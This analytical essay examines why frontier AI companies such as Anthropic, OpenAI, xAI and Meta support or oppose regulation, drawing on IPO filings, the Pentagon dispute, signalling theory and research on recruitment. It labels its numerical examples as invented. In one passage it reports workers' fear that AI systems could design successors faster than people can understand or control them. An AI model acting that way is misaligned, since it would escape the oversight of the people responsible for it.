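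Companies can be sued for misleading investors, which makes the filing more credible than a blog post. But the threat of a lawsuit also gives them a reason to list every risk they can think of. By warning that its safety positions might be expensive, Anthropic protected itself from later complaints without committing to any particular expense.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow its development of frontier models unless the whole industry did. That position is consistent with the collective-action argument for regulation, but it gives little assurance to anyone hoping the mission would restrain Anthropic without a law.

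Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence that the company will sometimes accept a loss. It refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" and of customers delaying purchases. But the dispute was over contract terms, not whether the government should regulate Anthropic. The founders were also still in charge, so their own beliefs explain the refusal just as well as the mission does.

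Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of the company's duty to balance profit against the public benefit. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in all. We cannot tell whether the duty lowered the price, because we don't know what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic were an ordinary corporation.

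### Does the structure bind Anthropic?

Critics argue that these arrangements leave Anthropic's management free to do what it would have done anyway. The trustees choose directors and give advice, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the terms described in the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Lobbying is part of both. A trustee who disliked the company's position on a bill could complain to the directors and eventually replace some of them, but the legislature would probably have voted by then.

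Critics also object to the trustees' backgrounds. At the time of the filing, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

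Some critics think no structure could bind a frontier company for long, because training frontier models takes enormous amounts of money, which investors will provide only if they expect a profit. A company that sacrificed too much for its mission would fall behind one that did not. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion, which it can pay only by selling a great deal of AI. These critics also note that the first version of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to plan its finances around a possible pause in training, and that Anthropic later removed that commitment.

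The mission's vagueness makes all of this harder to judge. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when that benefit became costly.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that its shareholders cannot replace the board for putting safety ahead of profit, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. The trustees do not need to be AI researchers to appoint directors who ask difficult questions, and a power they seldom use may still make executives more careful. The share sale also weakens the argument about investors' leverage, since buyers paid about $94 billion for shares that gave them almost no say. But Anthropic may need to raise money again,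 and many of its employees own shares, so it still has reasons to care about its share price.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's nonprofit board ever changed the company's position on a bill, though they may have done so privately. The closest known case involves employees. Critics, relying on unnamed sources, allege that Anthropic's leaders at first resisted supporting any state law and became less hostile to SB 1047 after staff objected. If this is true, the mission influenced the company through employees who believed in it, without the trustees acting. But the leaders may equally have given way because they feared losing staff.

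### Stated purpose and lobbying in other industries

Large companies in other industries often announce a purpose beyond profit, and researchers have compared these announcements with what the companies do. In August 2019, 181 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, signed a statement promising to serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Only one of the 48 that answered said its board had approved it.

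In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose with others in the same industries. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often and spent more on lobbying. Lobbying spending does not show whether a company supported or opposed regulation, but the findings do not support the idea that announcing a purpose makes a company more willing to accept regulation.

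In 2023 InfluenceMap, a think tank that scores companies' lobbying on climate policy, compared the climate pledges of nearly 300 of the world's largest companies with their attempts to influence policy. It judged 58% of them to be at risk of "net zero greenwash", its term for promising to eliminate emissions without supporting the policies needed to do it. This shows that a pledge is a poor guide to a company's lobbying, but not whether companies with pledges support climate policy more or less than similar companies without them.

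Early evidence gives little reason to think that a legal commitment does more than a pledge. J. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations it examined had published the public benefit report required by state law. Most such companies were small and probably did little lobbying. The listed ones, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are too few and varied to support firm conclusions. The software company Veeva would make a useful case study because it was an ordinary listed company from 2013 until it became a public benefit corporation in 2021, so its lobbying before and after the change could be compared.

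None of these companies gave an outside trust control of its board, so OpenAI and Anthropic may turn out differently, but anyone who expects them to should have to show why.

### The same mission can justify opposite stances

A company that cared only about its mission would still have to decide whether regulation served that mission. According to OpenAI's charter, working on safety policy was not enough, and the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affected society. On that view, a law that slows OpenAI down could harm humanity by letting a less careful competitor win.

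An example with invented numbers shows how little it takes to reverse the conclusion. A company believes there is a 5% risk of catastrophe if it builds very powerful AI first, and a 15% risk if a foreign competitor does. It has an even chance of being first, so the overall risk is 10%. A proposed law would reduce the company's own risk from 5% to 4%, but would not bind the competitor. If *s* is the company's chance of being first under the law, the overall risk becomes

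4*s* + 15(1 − *s*) = 15 − 11*s*

per cent. This is below 10% only if *s* is above 5/11, or about 45%. If the law reduces the company's chance of winning from 50% to 48%, the overall risk falls to about 9.7%, and the mission requires the company to support it. If its chance falls to 40%, the risk rises to 10.6%, and the same mission requires it to fight the law.

The company would have to estimate *s* itself, and its managers would find it convenient to believe that any expensive law would help someone worse win. An employee or trustee who disagreed could not settle the argument by quoting the mission.

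Anthropic has used its mission to support both slowing AI development and competing to advance it. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced models only weeks before the filing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as telling investors that Anthropic's core plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Both positions are compatible with developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit.

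A more specific mission would be easier to enforce. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival at least described an event people could recognise. The purpose in Anthropic's charter does not mention legislation, but a company could promise in its charter to support any law requiring outside tests of frontier models, unless its directors published their reasons for opposing it.

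## The case for reputation and recruitment

Most statements about regulation commit a company to much less than a promise in its charter to support outside testing, which would be hard to drop. If companies make these statements mainly for reputation, Anthropic supports safety bills because doing so helps it sell to cautious customers and hire researchers worried about safety. A company whose customers and staff care less about safety has less reason to support such bills.

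### When a stance is convincing

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains how a difficult action can reveal something that words cannot. Employers can't see how able a job applicant is. A degree can persuade them even if it taught her nothing useful, provided that less able people would find it too hard to get. Similarly, an AI firm's action can persuade people that it cares about safety if firms that care less would find the action too burdensome.

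Let *c* be the cost of a stance and *B* the profit a firm makes if people believe it cares about safety. A sincere firm also puts some value, *v*, on what the stance achieves, such as a safer industry. The stance separates sincere firms from insincere ones only if

*B* < *c* ≤ *B* + *v*

If the cost is below *B*, both kinds of firm take the stance, so observers can't tell them apart. If it is above *B* + *v*, even a sincere firm refuses.

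Endorsing a bill is usually cheap, even when obeying it would be expensive. If a law would cost a firm $50 million and the firm's endorsement makes it 2 percentage points more likely to pass, the endorsement costs the firm $1 million on average. The table compares endorsing a bill with giving up business, for a firm with a *B* of $50 million and a *v* of either zero or $100 million. All the figures are invented.

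| Action | Cost | Net gain if insincere | Net gain if sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endorse the bill** | $1 million | $49 million | $149 million |
| **Give up a $120 million contract** | $120 million | −$70 million | $30 million |
| **Give up $200 million of business** | $200 million | −$150 million | −$50 million |

Anthropic seems to have given up little by endorsing SB 53. It already had a published safety policy, so the law required little change. OpenAI and Google had also published safety frameworks, but neither endorsed the bill. If every firm gave up little by endorsing it and gained the same goodwill, all of them should have done so.

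Perhaps the others expected an endorsement to harm them more than it appeared to, because it would annoy the White House or encourage other states to pass stricter laws. They may also have expected to gain less. A firm that already sells itself as the safe choice can use an endorsement in its marketing, while Meta's advertisers would hardly notice one. In that case the gain, *B*, differs between firms, and the firm with the most to gain will take the stance whether or not it is sincere. Taking a stance despite the likely harm is therefore convincing evidence of sincerity only if we have some idea of what the firm stood to gain.

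The news site The State of AI makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's warnings about human extinction. It calls the subject "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, because being willing to name the danger was part of the company's brand.

### Whom the firms want to impress

AI firms have several audiences that want different things. Business customers want a supplier that will not embarrass them or suddenly lose access to its own models. Officials decide whose draft laws to read, and they also buy AI. Members of the public are subscribers and voters. Researchers are few, and a firm that loses them to a competitor may fall behind.

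A stance that impresses one audience can offend another. By July 2026, Axios described Anthropic as isolated from the Pentagon, the White House and much of the industry, even though employees across the leading AI firms increasingly shared its main worry. If Anthropic was managing its reputation, it was either doing so badly or putting researchers and customers ahead of the administration.

A good reputation is also worth money, but a firm can gain one by endorsing a bill even if the bill fails. A firm that wants to burden its competitors has to care about thresholds, exemptions and audit rules, because these determine which firms the bill burdens. If it only wants to look responsible, it needs a bill that people have heard of and can leave the details to others. We would expect such a firm to publicize its support but do little work on the text. Anthropic's long letter proposing amendments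 to SB 1047 does not fit that description well, though either sincere concern or competitive interest could explain it.

### Looking responsible to avoid regulation

A firm can also use its good reputation to persuade people that regulation is unnecessary. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this with experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded when companies joined voluntary environmental programmes. All three groups often demand environmental rules.

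Fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The response of activists and officials is particularly striking, because they should know more than most voters about how weak voluntary promises can be. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra explained that firms may be signalling that they are solving the problem themselves and that burdensome regulation is therefore not worth the trouble.

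The threat of regulation also changes how firms and activists behave towards each other. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm that can regulate itself and activists who can boycott it. If there is no government regulator, activists boycott the firm to make it improve its own conduct. When a regulator exists, the firm improves its conduct to prevent a law, and activists continue their boycott in the hope of getting one.

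The reputation explanation is awkward because it can predict both support for regulation and resistance to it. A firm might publish a safety policy so that legislators leave it alone, or endorse a mild law for the same reason. But we would not expect a firm that published a safety policy to prevent legislation to then ask for a law making that policy compulsory. Anthropic did so when it endorsed SB 53, so by then it was not trying to prevent all regulation, although it may still have hoped to prevent something stricter.

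In May 2024, 16 AI companies, including all five American frontier firms, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Participation was close to the industry-wide level that had the greatest effect in the experiments, yet California's legislature passed SB 1047 three months later. The promise may still have helped the bill's opponents persuade the governor. The experiments by Malhotra and his colleagues measured opinions about environmental rules, and people who fear a catastrophe may be harder to reassure than people who want less pollution.

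### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved much more money than an endorsement. The company already supplied its AI model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democracy, and that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought they might one day be critical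 to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to choose targets without a human.

Amodei published this on 26 February 2026, knowing the Pentagon had threatened to respond to a refusal by dropping Anthropic, using an emergency production law to force it to remove the restrictions, and labelling it a "supply chain risk". He said no American company had ever been given that label. On 4 March, Anthropic received a letter confirming the label.

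OpenAI took over the work. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that its deal was worth up to $200 million. Altman said his agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The two companies may therefore have differed less in their principles than the publicity suggested, although they disagreed about what assurances to accept from the government.

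Anthropic described the damage differently to its customers and to the court. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) reassured customers on 5 March that the label did not affect the "vast majority" of them, since it covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. A few days later the company sued, and its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions. Both statements could be true, because customers might stay away even if the label did not legally apply to them, but each also suited Anthropic's purpose in making it.

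The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the executives expected Anthropic to lose more than $150 million a year in revenue from current and planned Pentagon contracts. They also expected it to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. One partner had already switched to another company's model for a government project, which removed more than $100 million in expected revenue, and a financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract. Over 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

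The largest figures were projections, and Anthropic had a reason to make them high because it was asking a court for urgent help. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court did not suspend the label, although the judges thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the appeals court then upheld the label on 25 September. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case.

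It is less clear whether Anthropic's later troubles with the government resulted from its stance. In the summer, export controls took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for nearly three weeks. But officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had the Pentagon deal, so the government may have restricted both companies because of what their models could do.

### What happened to consumer demand

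Refusing the Pentagon made Anthropic popular with the public. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps. On 28 February, when OpenAI announced its deal, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as on the day before. Claude's American downloads roughly doubled in two days, rising by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day. On 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

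OpenAI lost few of its users. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% on the Saturday of the announcement, but on Sunday they were only 2% below the previous week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's, so a small shift of users from ChatGPT to Claude was a large proportional gain for Claude.

Claude was becoming popular before the dispute reached its height. 9to5Mac reports that it entered the top ten of Apple's American App Store on 13 February, after a Super Bowl campaign that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. According to EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company's paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. Some of the new subscribers must have joined because of the advertising or because they liked the product.

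At $20 a month, each new subscriber brings in $240 a year before the cost of serving them. To make up for the refusal, Anthropic would need roughly 625,000 extra subscribers if it lost $150 million in annual Pentagon revenue, and more than 8 million if it lost $2 billion. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers at the time, so gaining 625,000 looks possible and gaining 8 million unlikely.

Anthropic's business as a whole kept growing quickly. Booth, a journalist who covered the dispute, reported that its revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year, up from about $14 billion weeks earlier. Investors valued the company at about $380 billion in February and $965 billion by May. The refusal did not ruin the company, but nobody knows how much it would have grown without the dispute.

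In the signalling model, though, the refusal's value as evidence depends on what Anthropic expected when it refused. On 26 February it faced explicit threats and could not have known that its app would reach number one two days later. An insincere firm in that position would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, or looked for wording that both sides could present as a victory. The refusal is therefore better evidence of sincerity than any of Anthropic's endorsements.

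Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is not conclusive, because the company may have thought the Pentagon was bluffing, or feared its own staff's reaction more than the government's. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand people at those two companies had urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Anthropic, which recruits people who worry about AI, could have expected at least as much anger from its staff if it gave in. Losing a hundred researchers might have hurt it more than losing the contract. The dispute was also about contract terms rather than regulation.

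Amodei said in his February statement that Anthropic had also sacrificed several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is weaker evidence because the figure is his own and the policy also kept Claude away from Chinese competitors who might copy it.

### Whether purpose attracts staff

People who want meaningful work may accept less money for it. This is hard to test by comparing wages at different companies, because less able workers might also choose the more virtuous employers. Researchers have avoided the problem by randomly varying what job applicants learn about the same employer.

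Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran experiments in two online marketplaces for short jobs. Only some workers received information about the employer's social responsibility, and none knew they were in an experiment. On Elance, a site where freelancers bid for work, workers who had the information asked for 44% less to do the same job.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, which offers tasks lasting a few minutes, the average worker responded only slightly to learning that the employer was socially responsible. The best performers responded more, giving up the extra pay they normally wanted. This matters for AI firms, which compete hardest for a small number of outstanding people.

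Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggests that altruism was not the main reason. They seemed to conclude that an employer who was good to society would also treat them fairly. If AI researchers think the same way, a firm's support for safety rules could attract people who do not particularly fear AI but want an employer they can trust.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up their own company and advertised data-entry jobs in 12 American cities. They randomly varied what they told more than 1,100 interested people about the pay and the company's social responsibility. Raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour increased applications by about 32%. Describing the company as socially responsible increased them by 24% without the higher wage.

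The researchers then hired people and measured their work. The workers attracted by the socially responsible advertisement were faster and more accurate, and the researchers estimated that each unit of their output cost about 25% less to produce. By this estimate, a company with more than 411 such workers would profit from spending $1 million a year on social responsibility, even if no customer heard about it. List was Uber's chief economist during the data collection, and Uber was one of the two clients for the workers' output, but it did not pay for the research.

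Social responsibility can also make some workers behave worse. Hedblom and colleagues cite another experiment, by List and Fatemeh Momeni, in which it led some employees to cheat. One possible reason is that people who feel they have already done good allow themselves to do something bad.

AI researchers are very different from people doing data entry for $15 an hour. They often know a prospective employer's staff personally, and equity may matter more to them than salary. A firm's stance on regulation is also only a small part of what they could learn about it. Still, even a much smaller effect would be valuable. Suppose a firm employs 2,000 researchers at an average cost of $1 million a year each. If its reputation let it pay them 5% less, it would save $100 million a year, twice the $50 million cost of the law in the example above.

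### Who stays and who moves

A May 2025 comparison by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, seems to favour Anthropic on staff retention. Of employees hired at least two years earlier, 80% at Anthropic had stayed for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

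These figures fit the idea that a reputation for safety keeps staff, but they could also have several other causes. Anthropic was growing fast, so it had many jobs to offer people from OpenAI, and its employees had a financial reason to stay while its shares rose in value. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic, although Google had opposed SB 1047 unless legislators amended it, so a company can evidently keep its staff without supporting regulation.

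The data also predate Meta's recruiting campaign of mid-2025, when Altman said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers like these test how much employees value a firm's mission better than ordinary turnover does. If employees at two firms received similar offers, and more of them refused at the firm with the stronger mission, the size of the offers would indicate how much money the difference in mission was worth to them. Researchers would need to know who turned down an offer as well as who left.

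Recruiting people who care about safety can also backfire. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. He resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Employees who join a company for its ideals may publicly accuse it of hypocrisy, which gives it some reason to do what it says.

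### Whether employees change a company's position

If firms take stances to please their researchers, those stances should change when researchers demand something different. Employees have influenced AI companies before, most obviously when OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return in 2023. But their public campaigns on regulation have had little visible effect on their employers.

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. They wrote in a personal capacity, and many were contradicting their employers. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not change their positions before Newsom vetoed the bill later that month. Anthropic had become more favourable in August, before the letter, and critics allege that objections from its staff caused that change.

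The letter was a weak test of employees' power. The legislature had already passed the bill, so the companies had little left to negotiate, and the signatories asked the governor to act rather than threatening to quit. In 2026, the employees who opposed looser military restrictions addressed their own companies directly, but OpenAI still made its deal with the Pentagon.

A much larger petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they were particularly worried that AI systems would design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

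The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, almost half, although Google employs far more people. OpenAI employed 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. We would expect this if worried researchers choose to work at Anthropic, whether or not the company then makes them more worried.

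Some company leaders supported the petition. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken similar positions. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI followed the next week, proposing an international body that could slow development. The petition therefore cannot explain why either company took its position, though private discussions among the same employees might.

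Signing committed the companies to very little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text does not call for a pause and that its signatories disagree with each other. Under the signalling model, such a statement is weak evidence of who would accept a slowdown that cost money. The statement may have mattered more in Washington. A week later, when it had more than 1,300 signatures, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

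The pressure became more personal on 8 October, when the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio responded to Coxon's resignation with an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". An employee gives up far more by resigning than by signing a petition, so resigning is a more convincing sign of her beliefs. It can also hurt the company if she is hard to replace.

But resignations remove the people most likely to press from inside for stricter rules. If half of the 20 worried employees left the hypothetical 28-person company described earlier, the worried share of its staff would fall from 71% to 56%, and the ten who stayed might be less willing to object. Bengio's advice works best if many people leave together, or if each departure attracts enough attention to change what officials and customers think.

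No frontier firm clearly adopted a stricter position on regulation in response. That autumn, Amodei argued for slowing the most advanced development, but Anthropic had already asked in June for a way to do so. On 16 October, eight days after Bengio's appeal, Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, even after a summer of warnings of disaster from AI employees.

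Anthropic did respond when outsiders criticised the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. We would expect this correction from a company that cares about its reputation, but also from one that had simply drafted a clause badly. Employees may have had more influence in private, since people who can persuade their managers don't need to write an open letter.

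## Do stances change when a firm's interests change?

A firm's history can help show whether competitive interest, risk belief or mission drives its stance, even when each would explain the stance at any one moment. A stance driven by competitive interest should change when the firm's market position changes, while one driven by risk belief or a mission should last as long as that belief or mission does, whether the firm grows or shrinks. The order of events matters too, because a firm can't have changed its stance in response to a later event unless it anticipated that event.

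### When firms oppose, support or hedge

A firm's stance can also change while its market position and beliefs stay the same. In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) studied how companies responded to the European Union's Emissions Trading Scheme, a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. He argues that their strategies depended on whether they expected to gain or lose from the scheme and how much pressure for regulation they perceived.

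| | Low pressure for regulation | High pressure for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm expects to lose** | Opposes the rule | Hedges |
| **Firm expects to gain** | Stays out of the debate | Supports the rule |

A firm that hedges accepts that some rule is coming and tries to make it less costly, like the hypothetical firm that endorsed a weak bill once a strict one had become likely enough. Meckling thought hedging was becoming more common. He presented his model as probabilistic, so a few exceptions would not refute it.

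An AI firm that stops opposing rules and starts proposing them may therefore have changed its stance only because it expects officials to act. If so, it should lose interest in rules when the pressure to regulate falls. That pressure fell in Washington between Sam Altman's two appearances before the Senate.

### Altman before and after OpenAI

Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published in 2015 before OpenAI existed, proposed a new agency to regulate superhuman AI. Companies would periodically show it what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, they might have to keep development on computers with no network connection and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman thought technology was "often over-regulated", but made an exception when humanity's survival was in question. He thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts. VentureBeat noted at the time that Elon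 Musk and Bill Gates had made similar remarks before him, so the opinion was already respectable.

By May 2023 Altman ran the best-known AI company in the world, and he still wanted regulation. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. According to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, he called a licensing agency his "number one" recommendation. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records Senator Dick Durbin saying he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Altman's interests had changed since 2015 but his stance had not, which favours belief as the explanation. But a licence would now have protected OpenAI's lead, so the same stance had also become profitable.

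Two years later he took the opposite position. On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Fast Company Middle East dated this testimony to June 2026, but the transcript shows that he gave it more than a year earlier, well before his proposals of summer 2026.

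Cruz's wording made that answer likely, since few executives would defend anything heavy-handed. But Altman was also unenthusiastic about technical standards. When another senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set them, the three other executives said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He did agree that regulation should depend on risk.

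OpenAI was a market leader at both hearings, so a constant wish to protect its lead can't explain the reversal. But its interests had changed by the second hearing. It had more than 500 million weekly users and was building data centres as part of a $500 billion project, so it had more to lose from delays. A licensing requirement would also have protected it less, because it now had well-funded American rivals that could get a licence and Chinese rivals that might not need one.

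Altman may also have changed his mind about how much regulation would hurt the country. In 2015 he dismissed the worry that rules would let another country develop superhuman AI first, because American companies had a "huge head start". In 2025 he told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". The lead had in fact shrunk. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Unlike Altman, Abiri concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety for a lead that disappears within months. He thinks the argument about the race survives because it suits companies that want less oversight.

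Politics had also changed. In 2023 senators were looking for ways to restrain AI, while Cruz opened the 2025 hearing by praising President Trump for reversing most of the Biden administration's AI policy. The new administration may have encouraged Altman's change of emphasis, but the change began before Trump won the election. In July 2024 Altman warned that America's lead over authoritarian governments was "far from guaranteed", as Fortune (2024) reported, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next month.

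He was more consistent on international oversight. In May 2023 he proposed an authority to inspect the most advanced projects, and early in 2026 he again said that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). An international body is a distant prospect, and supporting one places little burden on a company until governments agree to create it.

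### Musk before and after xAI

Elon Musk wanted governments to oversee AI in 2014, when he had no AI company. He later helped to found OpenAI, partly because he worried about Google controlling very powerful AI (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). By August 2024 he was running xAI, which competed with both OpenAI and Google, and he supported SB 1047 although it would probably have covered his own models. He had favored oversight nine years before he started xAI, so his interest in the company can't have created that view, though the hope of slowing competitors that were ahead may have helped to preserve it.

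xAI's later lawsuits look like a reversal, but the best-documented one concerned a different kind of rule. Fast Company Middle East reports that xAI challenged a Colorado measure for restricting how developers design AI systems and program their answers on contentious subjects. The company argued that this violated the constitutional right to free speech, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. Somebody could object to that measure and still want tests for biological weapons.

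Musk and xAI have been friendlier towards rules about catastrophic risk. In 2025 xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not the rest of the code. It also gave the American government early access to a model for evaluation. When Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body in July 2026, Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". That praise didn't commit him to anything, so it is weaker evidence than his support for SB 1047, which the legislature was about to pass.

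### Meta before and after it closed its best models

Meta's objection to SB 1047 in 2024 was largely about open-weight models. If the burden on these models was Meta's main reason for opposing regulation, its opposition should have weakened when it stopped releasing the weights of its best models.

Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took Mark Zuckerberg's July 2025 remarks about open models as a sign that Meta might publish less, and Meta later kept its leading models closed. But its opposition to regulation did not soften in the way the explanation predicts. That summer it refused to sign the European code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and in September it put tens of millions of dollars into a political fund against AI rules it considered harmful. It did welcome the much weaker SB 53, with reservations.

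In August 2026 Meta partly returned to open models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta was publishing the weights of Muse Glimmer and would soon publish a version of one of its main models, Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would approve its safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them. Such self-regulation can reduce the demand for laws.

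Zuckerberg's views on government had barely changed. In an essay published with the new models, he argued for distributing superintelligence widely (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, 2026). He also said he preferred "close proactive collaboration" with the government to something more rigid (Citizen Digital, *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*).

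Meta's stance therefore stayed much the same while its models went from open to closed and partly back again. This fits a chief executive who sees little danger of catastrophe and worries more about concentrated power. Someone who favors the competitive-interest explanation could reply that Meta always meant to publish models again, and so still had reason to oppose rules that would make this harder. Testing would also be a burden on Meta whether its models were open or closed.

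### Anthropic from challenger to leader

Anthropic called for stronger regulation as its market position improved greatly between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, when it was a small challenger, it gave SB 1047 hesitant approval. In 2025, it supported disclosure laws. In June 2026, a month after investors valued it at $965 billion, it asked for the government to have the power to block model releases.

The commercial success came before the change in stance, as we would expect if competitive interest drove the change. A law that cost $50 million a year would take 5% of the revenue of a company earning $1 billion a year, but only 0.25% at $20 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual revenue rate by early 2026.

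Amodei's main explanation is that he waited for evidence about what form the risks would take. But he also writes in the same essay that Anthropic and other safety advocates concentrated on disclosure, export controls and data about jobs because these "felt like all that was possible", although they were not enough. If so, Anthropic's earlier positions were strategic preferences, and it had wanted stricter rules than it asked for. This may be true of 2025, when Washington was hostile to regulation, but it explains 2024 poorly. California's legislature passed a stricter bill that year than Anthropic had asked for, and Anthropic still did not ask the governor to sign it.

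The framework that Amodei released with his 2026 essay covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. But it exempts any company that earns $500 million or less from AI and spends $1 billion or less on AI research. Someone who wanted to drive out start-ups with paperwork would not have included that exemption.

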